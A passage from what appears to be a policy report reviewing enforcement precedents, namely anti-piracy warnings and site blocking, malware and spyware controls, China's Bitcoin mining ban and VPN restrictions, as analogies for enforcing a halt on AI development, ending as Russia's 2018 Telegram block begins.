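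The law's design may be part of the explanation. In Arnold and colleagues' mathematical model, someone who has never received a warning loses nothing by starting to pirate, because the first detection carries no penalty and the person can stop then. A higher chance of detection should make such people download less, but it gives them no reason to abstain. The survey did not show even that reduction, though it measured only how often people used the networks, not how much they downloaded.

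The two studies could both be right about what they measured. Arnold and colleagues compared French people with one another, so they would have missed a scare that affected everybody equally. Danaher and colleagues compared countries and had no data on what individuals pirated. The most likely cause of the extra iTunes sales is still the parliamentary debate and its press coverage. Arnold and colleagues attribute the sales to public education about legal services, but the agency's own campaigns began only in mid-2010, too late to explain a rise that started in March 2009.

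The agency followed the publicity with little legal action. It sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second ones, but by December 2013 only 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 first warnings. According to the technology blog opendotdotdot, the only disconnection the agency obtained was suspended. France Telecom reportedly noticed sharp rises in streaming and encrypted traffic soon after the law took effect, which suggests that some people had moved to channels the agency could not see (Monica H, *Giblin(2014) Evaluating Graduated Response*, 2015). The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin found "scant evidence that the law actually reduces infringement" (quoted in Techdirt, *Does The 'Three Strikes' Approach Work, In Any Sense?*, 2013).

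The scheme cost about €12 million a year to run. Danaher and colleagues estimated that it added €13.8 million a year to iTunes music revenue. Their estimate doesn't include films or sales at other stores.

Britain's Parliament passed a law for a similar scheme in 2010, hoping to cut infringement by 75%, but more than three years later a dispute over who should pay was still holding up the first warning (Giblin 2014). In Ireland, record companies sued Eircom, the largest internet provider, which settled by agreeing to cut off repeat offenders permanently. A later version of the scheme suspended them for a week after a third notice and for a year after a fourth. The Irish High Court remarked that it was likely to be "deeply unfair" if Eircom alone had to enforce such a scheme. Eircom had about 40% of the market, and customers who feared disconnection could switch to a competitor.

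### Closing one site, and blocking many

Film studios relied more on action against websites. Some pirate sites, known as cyberlockers, store the files themselves. Others only link to files stored elsewhere or help BitTorrent users find one another. Police can shut a site down by seizing its servers if the host country cooperates. Otherwise, a court can order local internet providers to block the site. Providers usually do this by refusing to look up its domain name for their customers, which leaves the files in place.

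*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studies three British blocks and reviews earlier research on shutdowns and blocks elsewhere. In the table, the Megaupload results come from Danaher and Smith and from Peukert and colleagues; the kino.to result comes from Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert; and the Dutch result comes from Poort and colleagues.

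| Action | Did the files disappear? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of Megaupload, a cyberlocker | Yes | Digital revenue from Hollywood films up 6.5–8.5%; cinema revenue up for big films and down for small ones |
| Shutdown of kino.to, a German link site | No | No rise in legal viewing; more piracy on other sites, including new ones |
| Dutch block of The Pirate Bay | No | No lasting fall in piracy |
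| British block of The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | No lasting rise in legal viewing; more visits to other pirate sites |
| British block of 19 sites, 2013 | No | Visits to paid streaming sites up 8% |
| British block of 53 sites, 2014 | No | Visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% |

Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of files, mostly pirated, and when it closed, every link to them stopped working. To replace it, someone would have had to find and upload the files again, whereas a replacement for kino.to needed only a new list of links. A published AI model is easy to restore compared with Megaupload. Kimi K3's weights take up about a sixteen-thousandth of the space that Megaupload's files did, and anyone who has downloaded them can post them again.

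The British blocks applied to almost the whole country at once, because the six providers under court order had 98% of the market. Danaher and colleagues therefore compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all. If blocking works, the heavy users should change their behaviour most. For the 2014 block, the researchers had web-visit records for 24,620 people from August 2014 to February 2015. For the earlier blocks, a privacy policy limited them to averages for ten groups of at least 200 users.

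In 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. For each monthly visit a person had made to those sites before the block, their visits to paid services such as Netflix rose by 1.04% more than they would have without it. Across all affected users, this amounts to a 7% increase, or 12% counting only people observed in all seven months. The increase is small in absolute terms, about one extra viewing session per person every four to six months.

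The 2012 block of The Pirate Bay reduced visits to it by 80% to 95%, but its heaviest users went to other BitTorrent sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites worked better because people no longer knew where else to go. Finding a new pirate site takes time, and an unfamiliar one may carry malware. It seems less likely that the larger block worked by making people fear tougher enforcement, because fear should have reduced visits to all kinds of unblocked pirate sites. In 2013, visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell, but visits to unblocked BitTorrent sites did not. Several of the blocked sites had provided links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made the files there harder to find.

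However, blocking 19 sites may have appeared more effective than blocking one partly because users had more legal alternatives by then. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and few people in the sample used paid streaming yet. By late 2013, most groups were visiting paid sites more often even before the 19 sites were blocked.

The results for 2013 are also less certain than those for 2014, because they rest on ten groups, and under the most conservative test the increase in paid viewing falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers followed users for only three months after each block, which would have been too short to detect the reversal in Sweden. Their research centre received funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, which they say had no control over the work.

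Search engines can make pirated files harder to find without blocking anything. Sivan and colleagues showed in a 2019 experiment that people watched more films legally when a search engine ranked pirate links lower. Reimers found that e-book sales rose 15% when a company had pirated copies removed from websites and search results. Neither measure required anyone to monitor readers or viewers. But penalties for film pirates seem to have done little for cinemas. McKenzie studied warning schemes in six countries and found no increase in box office revenue.

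### Streaming as a rival explanation

Cheap legal streaming spread during the same years as warnings and website blocks, so a fall in piracy after 2009 could be due to streaming or to enforcement. Danaher and colleagues estimated that Britain's 2014 block brought paid streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers. Netflix alone gained 1.9 million British subscribers between 2014 and 2015, and even the higher estimate equals only about 3% of that gain. Streaming was growing quickly with or without enforcement. Among people who had hardly used the blocked sites, average visits to paid services rose from 1.5 to 2.2 a month over the same period.

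Streaming explains the long-term trend better than it explains the sudden changes measured after enforcement. Streaming services grew gradually, while Swedish traffic fell in a single day. Comparisons between countries, or between heavy and light pirates, also remove whatever growth in streaming the two sides had in common.

The effect of the law is harder to isolate in Sweden. Beard (2009), in *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy*, reported that the country's music sales had risen by 18% that year after a long worldwide slump, and treated the new law as one of two possible causes. Spotify, a Swedish music streaming service, had opened to the public the previous October. It also opened in Norway and Finland, which limits how much of the gap between the countries it can explain, but it may have grown faster in Sweden. The rise in digital sales that outlasted the fear of prosecution could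 have come from Spotify, or from people who tried a legal service out of fear and stayed because they liked it.

A legal alternative also has to be good enough to compete with piracy. By 2008 iTunes had sold five billion songs, yet the record industry still estimated that 95% of music downloads were unauthorised. Buying songs one at a time, often with copy protection that restricted their use, did not compete well with taking them for free. Streaming nearly any song for a flat monthly fee was a much closer substitute. Techdirt pointed out that even the industry's report for 2011, which cited the French study as proof that warnings worked, had many pages on streaming as a way to reduce piracy.

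An AI halt could rely only partly on this kind of substitution. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which might satisfy most of them. But a developer who wants a more capable model than any yet built would have no legal alternative.

### Blocking the wrong sites

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) attributes both underblocking (missing the intended target) and overblocking (blocking something else) to the imperfect rules and outdated lists that censors rely on. Closer inspection would reduce these errors but takes more resources, so censors usually check most traffic quickly and examine only a little in depth.

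The amount of overblocking depends largely on what the provider blocks. The British blocks targeted website names, which is precise but easy to escape, because a pirate can register a new name and copy the site there. Blocking the server's numerical address is harder to escape, but many unrelated websites can share one address. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that blocking the addresses on security companies' lists of malicious addresses now causes little collateral damage, because many of them host only one site. But pirates who use the same delivery networks as ordinary businesses are much harder to isolate.

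A live football broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends, so a court hearing for each pirate site would take too long. Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024, gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address after a rights holder reports it. In October 2024 it blocked a Google Drive address, and Italians could not download their own files for several hours. In early 2025, Spanish providers began blocking Cloudflare addresses during matches under a court order obtained by the football league. Cloudflare delivers web pages for millions of sites, so shops and other businesses with no connection to football went offline along with the pirate streams.

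### *Cox v. Sony* and the internet providers

American record companies wanted internet providers to disconnect customers who kept pirating, and tried to make providers pay damages if they did not. Five large providers agreed to a voluntary system of six warnings, which began in 2013. Its harshest penalties were a slower connection or a persistent alert on the customer's screen. Cox Communications was less cooperative. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that the labels sued Cox in 2018 for ignoring more than 163,000 notices about customers who had pirated over 10,000 songs. The labels had evidence that the manager who handled such complaints had told his team to "F the DMCA." In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion.

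An appeals court set aside the damages in 2024 but left Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. The Supreme Court reversed the liability ruling on March 25, 2026. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, not if it merely knew what customers were doing. The labels can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court reasoned that Cox had done neither and that internet access has many lawful uses.

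All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but two did not join the majority's opinion. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that the Court should have left room for other kinds of liability. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the decision overturned decades of lower-court rulings that had treated knowledge as sufficient for liability. It describes the case as the third, after Betamax and *Grokster*, in which the Court applied old rules on indirect liability to a new technology.

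The ruling removed most of the legal pressure on American providers to police their customers, but it did not prevent Congress from giving them specific duties by statute. The British blocks worked this way, with courts ordering providers to act without holding them responsible for the piracy. Two bills introduced in 2025, the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act in the House and the Block BEARD Act in the Senate, would let copyright owners ask federal courts for similar orders against foreign pirate sites.

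## 2001–2026: Controls on malware and spyware

Piracy was popular, but hardly anyone defends malicious software (malware), such as programs that steal passwords or lock a hospital's records for ransom. Governments have therefore had little trouble agreeing to outlaw it, and technology companies have readily helped the police fight it. Even so, most of the police operations that researchers have measured reduced attacks for only weeks or months. There has been less agreement about controlling hacking tools, because people who defend computers use many of the same programs as attackers, and even less about controlling spyware, because governments buy it.

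### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, was the first international treaty on computer crime. Most of its offences are acts, such as breaking into a computer or intercepting data, but Article 6 requires members to outlaw making, selling, distributing or possessing programs meant for those crimes. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters feared a black market in hacking tools and wanted to stop it "at the source."

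The Budapest Convention's drafters debated at length which programs Article 6 should cover. If it covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a program had no other use. If it covered every program, guilt would depend entirely on the defendant's intent. As a compromise, the article applies only if the program is designed or adapted primarily for committing an offence and the person intends it to be used for one. It exempts tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer. Members could also opt out of most of the article, as long as they outlawed trading in passwords and access codes.

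Security work depends on that exemption. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks, and the testers use programs such as Metasploit, a free toolkit that criminals also use. *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a survey of malicious servers by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that most of the offensive tools it tracked had both legitimate and malicious users. A prosecutor cannot tell the two apart by reading the code, and has to prove intent from messages, advertisements or payments, which police usually obtain only once they have a suspect.

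Countries differed on what they criminalised. A 2006 British law made it a crime to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used for an offence, which is easier to prove than intent. After Germany passed its own law in 2007, some researchers took their tools offline. Two years later, Germany's Constitutional Court interpreted the law as not covering ordinary dual-use tools. The United Nations convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, also includes an offence of misusing devices, according to the SIRIUS Project, a European Union programme for investigators.

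Russia, where many ransomware groups operate, never joined the Budapest Convention, and its constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Other countries' police have no power there, despite broad agreement that malware is harmful.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Arab uprisings of 2011 revealed that repressive governments had bought Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by negotiating new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that had also set limits on encryption. Members added "intrusion software" to their control list in December 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

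The definition covered software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools" or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. Members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They aimed the controls at the surveillance packages that companies such as Italy's Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies.

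The US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version in May 2015. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register, would require exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally refuse licences for products that had or supported "zero-day exploits," which take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker. The draft expressly covered penetration-testing products and unpublished vulnerability research. It drew 264 public comments.

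Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had many foreign graduate students. Under the draft, sharing controlled technology with them would count as an export, as it had for cryptographers under the arms regulations. The draft exempted published work, but companies usually share details of a flaw under a confidentiality agreement. Bratus (2015) said his research on electricity-grid devices would have been impossible without such an agreement.

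Bratus also objected to controls on software that "communicates with" intrusion software. Defenders study captured malware by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment built to interact with it. Read literally, the controls covered sandboxes and some tools that rescue files from ransomware. Officials replied that researchers could still send each other samples of malicious code. But Bratus pointed out that researchers also need to explain why the code works, and that this explanation enables readers to write more of it. An AI halt that exempted safety research would face a similar problem if explaining how a model works also helped people build a better one.

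Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports, defended the draft rules in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), arguing that they did not restrict research into exploits or even their sale. The official guidance supported this for finished exploits. But researchers had good reason to worry, because under the same guidance, information required to develop, test or refine intrusion software would have needed a licence.

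The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow the wording. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the controls into its national rules. A year later the members agreed that the controls would apply to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "communicate with," and would exempt technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

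The United States issued its own rule in October 2021. It took effect on March 7, 2022 (International Trade Insights), more than eight years after Wassenaar members had agreed on the original controls. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) explains that companies could export the controlled products to most countries without a licence. They generally needed a licence to sell to government customers in countries such as Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, for example when the exporter was helping to respond to an attack. The law firm warned that the rule was complicated enough to discourage some legitimate work.

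### Attack-for-hire websites

Websites known as booters charge $10 to $20 a month to flood a target's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. Booters are among the best-measured criminal services, because researchers run decoy computers that record attacks and many booters display a running total of their attacks.

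Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), estimated how many attacks there would have been each week without police action, given the season and the long-term trend. In their model, an intervention multiplies the expected number of attacks by

e^*β*,

where *β* is a coefficient estimated from the data. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *β* was −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68, so attacks fell by 32%. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used the same kind of model for two later waves of seizures. The last column of the table multiplies the fall by its duration to give a rough total of the attacks avoided.

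| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks avoided, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai malware, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
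| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

The longest-lasting effect came after an FBI agent telephoned the owner of HackForums, a large online forum where booters advertised. The owner closed the section for booters and banned their adverts. A replacement forum attracted only about 800 members. However, police had arrested the operators of vDOS, a major booter, seven weeks before the closure, which may explain part of the fall.

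Takedowns could also provoke retaliation. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks.

Researchers disagree about how well the December 2018 operation worked. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic through a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly resumed under a new domain name. Collier and colleagues found a larger effect, and suggest that the other study missed some of it by not adjusting for the season. They say attacks normally increase around Christmas, so the operation could have worked even if the total stayed flat. Vu and colleagues, however, note that declines around Christmas are also common, and treat their own estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

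The 2022 operation did lasting damage to many of the businesses it targeted. Of the 48 booters that police seized, 23 never came back. The others returned after a median of one day, but their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still recovered within about six weeks, because customers found other services. All the booters seized in a second wave in May 2023 reopened, after a median of two days. Vu and colleagues suspect that the first wave had driven out the less committed operators and left those hardest to discourage. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

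British police also tried to influence the customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets had been increasing throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The benefit disappeared soon after the adverts ended. In 2022 the agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest lasted only about a week.

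### Emotet, Lumma Stealer and Cobalt Strike

Criminals used Emotet, a network of infected computers, to deliver other groups' malware. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used that control to delete Emotet from infected machines. Ukrainian police arrested two suspected members. Emotet returned that November with the help of another criminal network. Deleting the malware forced the operators to start again with new victims, but enough of the people and code remained for them to do so.

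Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and files, recovered faster. Its developer rents it to other criminals, who infected nearly 395,000 Windows computers in the two months before police and Microsoft acted against it in May 2025 (Goodin, 2026, *Once-hobbled Lumma Stealer is back with lures that are hard to resist*). Police and Microsoft seized about 2,300 domains that the malware used. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) described the modest aim of slowing the criminals down and cutting their profits.

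The developer said police had broken into the main server but could not seize it because it was in a country where they had no access. SecurityWeek reported that hundreds of new control addresses appeared within weeks. That autumn, somebody published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members. According to the security company Trend Micro, activity then fell sharply and many customers moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC. Lumma activity picked up again in the week of October 20, and by February 2026 the security company Bitdefender was reporting a surge (Paganini 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*).

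The campaign against Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product, targeted only the pirated copies that criminals use. In 2023 the product's owner, Fortra, obtained a US court order with Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations. The order, based partly on copyright law, let them take down servers running these copies. In a separate operation in June 2024, police in several countries took nearly 600 internet addresses out of use. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

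Recorded Future's data suggest a smaller change. Cobalt Strike's share of the servers it linked to offensive tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Some of this decline came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, and the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell only slightly. Recorded Future counts all the servers it detects and Fortra counts unauthorised copies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Criminals still have Cobalt Strike's leaked source code, and they have alternatives. RedGuard's share of the servers grew from about 2% to 5% over the same period. Metasploit, which accounted for more than 10%, is free and open source, so its owner cannot use a copyright claim to remove copies.

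### LockBit and the loss of trust

Ransomware groups encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand payment. One group, LockBit, provided the software and a website for publishing stolen files, while partners called affiliates carried out most of the attacks and shared the ransoms. The security company Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit.

In February 2024 police from ten countries seized LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. They froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, arrested two people, and tried to ruin LockBit's reputation. They used the group's website to publish what they had learned about it and to show affiliates who logged in that the police had their details. They also revealed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete if victims paid. In May they named its alleged leader, a Russian who remains at large.

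LockBit put up a new website within days and soon claimed many more victims, though researchers suspected that some of the claims were old or invented. The group was quiet for most of 2025, according to Arete, a company that helps victims of ransomware. That year somebody leaked a database from LockBit's new system, including the names and passwords of 75 users. Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* (2025) reported that the group attacked at least a dozen organisations in September. LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, about 8% of the total, which made it the fourth-largest group, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). After two years, it had recovered only part of its former share.

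Ransomware as a whole did not decline. Groups listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. This probably overstates the growth in attacks, because groups mostly list victims who refuse to pay, and the share who pay has fallen to a record low. According to Check Point Research, affiliates tend to scatter after a police operation, and the surviving groups recruit them. LockBit also shifted its attacks away from the countries that pursued it. The American share of its victims fell from over half to 21% in early 2026.

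LockBit's case suggests that losing affiliates' trust hurts a criminal group for longer than other kinds of pressure do. A criminal can rent a new server in a day, but affiliates must trust the group to pay them and keep their names secret. But Operation Cronos combined seizures, arrests, frozen accounts and exposure, so nobody can say how much each contributed. When exposure came separately, as with Lumma, the effect seems to have lasted only weeks.

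Arrests and sentences had the least reliable effect. Collier and colleagues found that some well-publicised court cases coincided with a fall in attacks and others did not. They also describe research on PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. This reduced revenue, but vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Booters have since moved mainly to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for casual customers. The research measured customers and revenue, so it can't be used to tell whether attacks fell, or for how long.

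### Commercial spyware

Companies that sell spyware to governments should be easier to control than criminal gangs because they have offices, investors and named directors. The best known is NSO Group of Israel, whose program Pegasus can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments for fighting crime and terrorism, but researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists and politicians.

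In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply them. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. The company survived, and a group of American investors bought it in 2025.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 phones. A federal judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and the following May a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. An injunction like this requires little government monitoring, because WhatsApp watches its own network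 and has a strong incentive to report violations, but it protects only WhatsApp.

The US Treasury took stronger action against Intellexa, a group of companies behind a rival program called Predator. In March 2024 it froze any American assets of Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, an associate and five companies, and barred Americans from doing business with them. It sanctioned five more people and another company that September, but lifted the sanctions on three people in December 2025, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. In 2025 Recorded Future was still tracking Predator, as well as spyware from Candiru, which had been blacklisted four years earlier. It also reported that the use of commercial spyware was rising.

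Export controls may have helped to put one spyware vendor out of business. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher, a Munich company, for allegedly selling spyware to Turkey without the licence that European rules had required since 2015. FinFisher filed for insolvency in 2022, after prosecutors seized its accounts. But other vendors have moved or changed their names. Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, ran his spyware business from Cyprus and then from Greece, with companies in several other European countries.

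In 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, identified 435 companies, investors and individuals in this market, across 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors. A year later its total was 561 in 46 countries, partly because better research found many that had been in the market for years. The additions included 20 American investors, bringing their number to 31, although the US government had done more than any other to punish vendors.

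Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the spyware trade. Israel did not join the founding declaration. In April 2025 more than twenty countries supported a code of practice that calls for export licensing, oversight of government use and penalties for irresponsible vendors. The code is voluntary and does not ask governments to stop buying spyware. In August 2025 US immigration authorities revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a vendor founded in Israel. The previous administration had suspended the contract for review.

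## 2017–2026: State bans on VPNs, cryptocurrency mining and mixing software

China, Russia and the United States could restrict cryptocurrency mining, VPNs and mixing software more easily than police could pursue malware gangs, because users needed electricity, a network connection or a way to pay. Police could rarely see the gangs' machines. China cut off power to cryptocurrency mines in 2021. To restrict VPNs, Russia put state-controlled filters inside its telecommunications companies. The United States imposed financial sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from and that nobody could switch off. All three restrictions reduced the activity they targeted, but a good deal of it survived.

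### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin has no central operator. Computers compete to add entries to its public ledger by guessing numbers until one fits a rule, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The software for this "mining" is free, but a miner needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity to make a profit. China's ban on mining is therefore the closest precedent for a ban on large computations.

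In June 2021 Chinese authorities closed cryptocurrency mines across the country and told banks to stop handling cryptocurrency payments. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* gives financial stability and energy saving as the official reasons. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had been tracking miners' locations, and commercial data companies have since made their own estimates.

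| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Over 75% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| November 2025 | 15–20% | CryptoQuant |

Much of the decline came before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

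The Cambridge figures rely on data from a few mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and split the rewards. The pools tell the researchers where their members' internet addresses are, and the researchers assume that other miners are spread around the world in the same way. These pools represent a minority of world mining, and miners can disguise their addresses, which Chinese miners had a strong reason to do after the ban.

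This probably explains the reported share of zero. PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* called it "proof positive that China's crackdown has worked," but the next data put China's share of bitcoin mining at about 22% in September 2021, a month later. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* attributes the rise to covert mining. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mines in a month, so many of the machines had probably been running all along.

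### Where the miners went

World mining fell by 38% after the crackdown, then recovered by 20% over July and August, according to Citi Newsroom. Rauchs reports in *Geographic shift* that between April and August the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%.

These shares exaggerate how much mining moved. If China's 46% disappeared, the American share of what was left would rise to 16.8 ÷ 54, or 31%, without any new machines. Total capacity is a better measure. If the world had 100 units of mining capacity before the crackdown, 46 of them in China, a 38% fall followed by a 20% recovery would leave 62 × 1.2, or about 74 units. Within roughly two months, miners outside China would have grown from 54 units to 74, replacing about 44% of what China lost. This is an upper estimate, because some of the "foreign" machines were in China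 with disguised addresses.

Displacement also caused trouble for the countries that received the miners. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut its miners off in January 2022.

The ban made mining more profitable for anyone who ignored it. Bitcoin pays out a nearly fixed number of coins per day, so when 38% of the competition disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 1.6 times as many coins.

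By 2025 Chinese mining was growing again. Bitcoin News ranked China third in the world, behind the United States and Russia. Secret mines were reportedly concentrated in remote parts of Xinjiang. Equipment sales data, which don't depend on internet addresses, support these estimates. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025).

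Bitcoin miners in China were doing almost twice as much computation four years after the ban as before it, even though their share of the worldwide total had fallen to 14%. Miners worldwide made about 180 billion billion guesses per second at their peak in May 2021, and more than 1,100 billion billion in late 2025. China's part works out at roughly 83 billion billion before the ban and 154 billion billion in late 2025. Newer machines need much less electricity per guess, so the power used for mining in China may not have risen. The ban may therefore have saved energy compared with having no ban, but it did not stop the amount of computation from growing. A limit on AI training would face the same problem as chips improve.

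### How the provinces looked for miners

Chinese officials mostly used electricity records to find cryptocurrency mines. In June 2021 Sichuan, which has plentiful hydropower, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days and to search for others among their customers. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, opened a hotline for reporting mines, including those disguised as data centres to get cheap power.

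Some provinces also searched network traffic. Jiangsu's telecommunications regulator reported about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining. The mining used around 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 11 megawatts, but sent only about 137 megabits per second, which one good household connection could carry. Because miners exchange so little data, officials had to identify them by the content of their traffic, whereas a power company could spot them by their unusually large electricity bills.

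China could detect large mines, but enforcement depended on sustained political will, and local officials were not always willing to look. Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had helped a company run more than 160,000 mining machines, which at times used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had statistics falsified to hide it. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The later revival of mining may also have resulted more from official tolerance than from concealment. LexisNexis reports that miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces, and one executive quoted by Blockhead thought regional economic interests were making policy more flexible.

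Mining is also easier to hide and move than frontier AI training. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can split a large mine among many small sites. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which makes them harder to scatter.

### VPNs in China

VPNs let people bypass national filters as well as blocks on pirate sites. China inspects internet traffic that crosses its border and blocks much of the foreign web. In January 2017 the government announced a campaign against unapproved VPNs, though companies could still lease approved connections. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store that July, and in December a court sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN access. The authorities have punished sellers far more harshly than users.

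Nobody has a reliable count of how many Chinese people use VPNs. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* describes how researchers used volunteers' servers to detect blocking of the anonymity network I2P in China and four other countries, but such tests measure what a state blocks, not how many people get around the blocking.

An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019, suggests that many people would not use a VPN even if they had one. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit those sites, the students became more interested in them and stayed interested after the encouragement ended. A filter can therefore work well on people who don't yet know the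 value of what it blocks, much as 40-bit encryption limits worked on people who kept their browser's default settings.

### Russia's failed block of Telegram, 2018–2020

Russia began with a similar law, which from November 2017 required VPN companies to block the same sites as Russian internet providers did or be blocked themselves (Meduza, *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet*, 2026). Ordinary people could still legally use a VPN.

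The first large test involved Telegram, a messaging app that news outlets and politicians also use to publish to large audiences. Telegram had refused the security service's demand for the keys to decrypt messages, saying it did not have them. On April 16, 2018, the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered providers to block the app.

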